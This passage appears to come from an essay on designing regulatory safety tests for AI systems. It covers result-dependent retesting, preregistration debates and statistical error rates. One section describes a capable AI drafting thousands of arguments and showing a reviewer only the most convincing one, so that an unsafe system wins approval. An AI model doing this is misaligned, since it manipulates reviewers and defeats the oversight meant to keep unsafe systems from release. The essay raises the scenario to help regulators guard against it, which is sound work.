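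Now suppose the laboratory grades the answers first. The company then persuades it to replace only the requests that the chatbot failed, arguing that their wording may have been at fault, and to count the new results instead. The chatbot now fails the test only if it fails both an original request and its replacement. If the two failures are independent, the chance of this is 4 in a million for each request (0.002²), and the chatbot passes the whole test 98.8% of the time (0.999996²⁹⁹⁵). Both departures could look like routine corrections, but the second depends on the results.

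Departing from the fixed criteria can also make a test more severe. If the laboratory notices that its grading key doesn't count dangerous answers in foreign languages, it can start counting them, which makes an unsafe chatbot more likely to fail.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, objects that even well-meant departures from a plan make the error rate impossible to know. For example, a researcher might plan to compare two groups with Student's *t*-test, which assumes that both groups vary by the same amount. If the data violate that assumption, the researcher may sensibly switch to Welch's *t*-test, which doesn't need it. But other samples would have called for other tests, each adding another chance of a false positive. Nobody knows how many such tests there would have been, so nobody can calculate the overall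 error rate. Forbidding all departures avoids this problem, but researchers will then sometimes use an invalid test. Rubin thinks fixed plans work best where people already understand their tests very well, as in factory quality control. Tests of frontier AI are not nearly that well understood.

One-way binding partly answers this objection. If a system has to pass the original test as well as any test the reviewer adds, the added tests can only lower an unsafe system's chance of approval. But they may also reject safe systems, and nobody can say in advance how many. One-way binding also can't repair an original test that was invalid from the start.

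Whatever rule a regulator adopts, someone has to record departures from the criteria. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that all but two departed from their plans and only one disclosed every departure.

### A strong argument that nobody foresaw

Evidence that nobody planned to collect can still be very strong. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), the philosopher Deborah Mayo describes finding a dent in her 1976 Camaro. She looked for a car whose tail fin matched the dent perfectly and concluded that a car of that make had caused it. She used the dent both to form the hypothesis and to test it, but the inference was sound because it was practically impossible for anything else to leave that shape. Similarly, a DNA database search can identify a criminal whom nobody suspected, if false matches are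 extremely rare.

A capable AI can find convincing arguments for an unsafe system by drafting many and keeping the best. Suppose it drafts 10,000, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of convincing the reviewer. About ten of them would work. The reviewer sees only the best one and doesn't know how many the AI discarded. Before giving weight to an unforeseen argument, a reviewer should ask how likely they would be to see one this good if the system were unsafe. If the applicant's AI wrote the argument, this is probably very likely. A new result from an outside laboratory is much better evidence, as long as the applicant could not have chosen it from thousands of others.

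If there is an unforeseen argument that a system is more dangerous than the criteria assume, the reviewer should withhold approval and have the laboratory investigate. If the argument is that a system is safe despite missing a criterion, the reviewer should reject the submission but turn the argument into a prediction that can be tested. For example, if bad wording really caused the chatbot's failures, the chatbot should pass a new test with better wording. People who have not seen its answers should decide which requests to reword, and the laboratory should then draw a completely new set of requests. The second test will probably reveal a mistaken explanation, though it will also delay a company whose explanation is right.

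Second attempts also give unsafe systems another chance to pass by luck, so the regulator has to decide at the start how many to allow. A chatbot exactly at the limit of 1 failure in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 9.75% chance of passing at least one of two. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the laboratory would need 3,675 requests per attempt instead of 2,995.

A delay can lead to deaths that the rejected system would have prevented. The regulator can plan for this, for instance by allowing a supervised release to a small number of users while the second test runs. It should write the conditions for that release before it knows which applicant will ask for one.
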